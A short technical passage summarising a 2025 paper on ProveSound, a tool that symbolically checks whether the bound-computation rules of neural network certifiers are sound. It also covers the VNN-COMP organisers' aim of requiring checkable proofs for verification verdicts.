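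*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) presents ProveSound, which checks the rules that a developer has specified for computing bounds. It represents all networks up to a chosen size by one symbolic network and uses a solver to check whether any of them breaks a rule. The result holds for every network within the size limits, including untested networks and those made by an attacker, but a separate program that implements the same rules can still contain a bug or round differently. The VNN-COMP organisers also aim, in the long term, to require tools to produce a proof that others can check for each "proved" verdict. Checking such proofs would expose a mistake like the one in auto_LiRPA without anyone finding a counterexample, provided that the checker doesn't share the faulty code.
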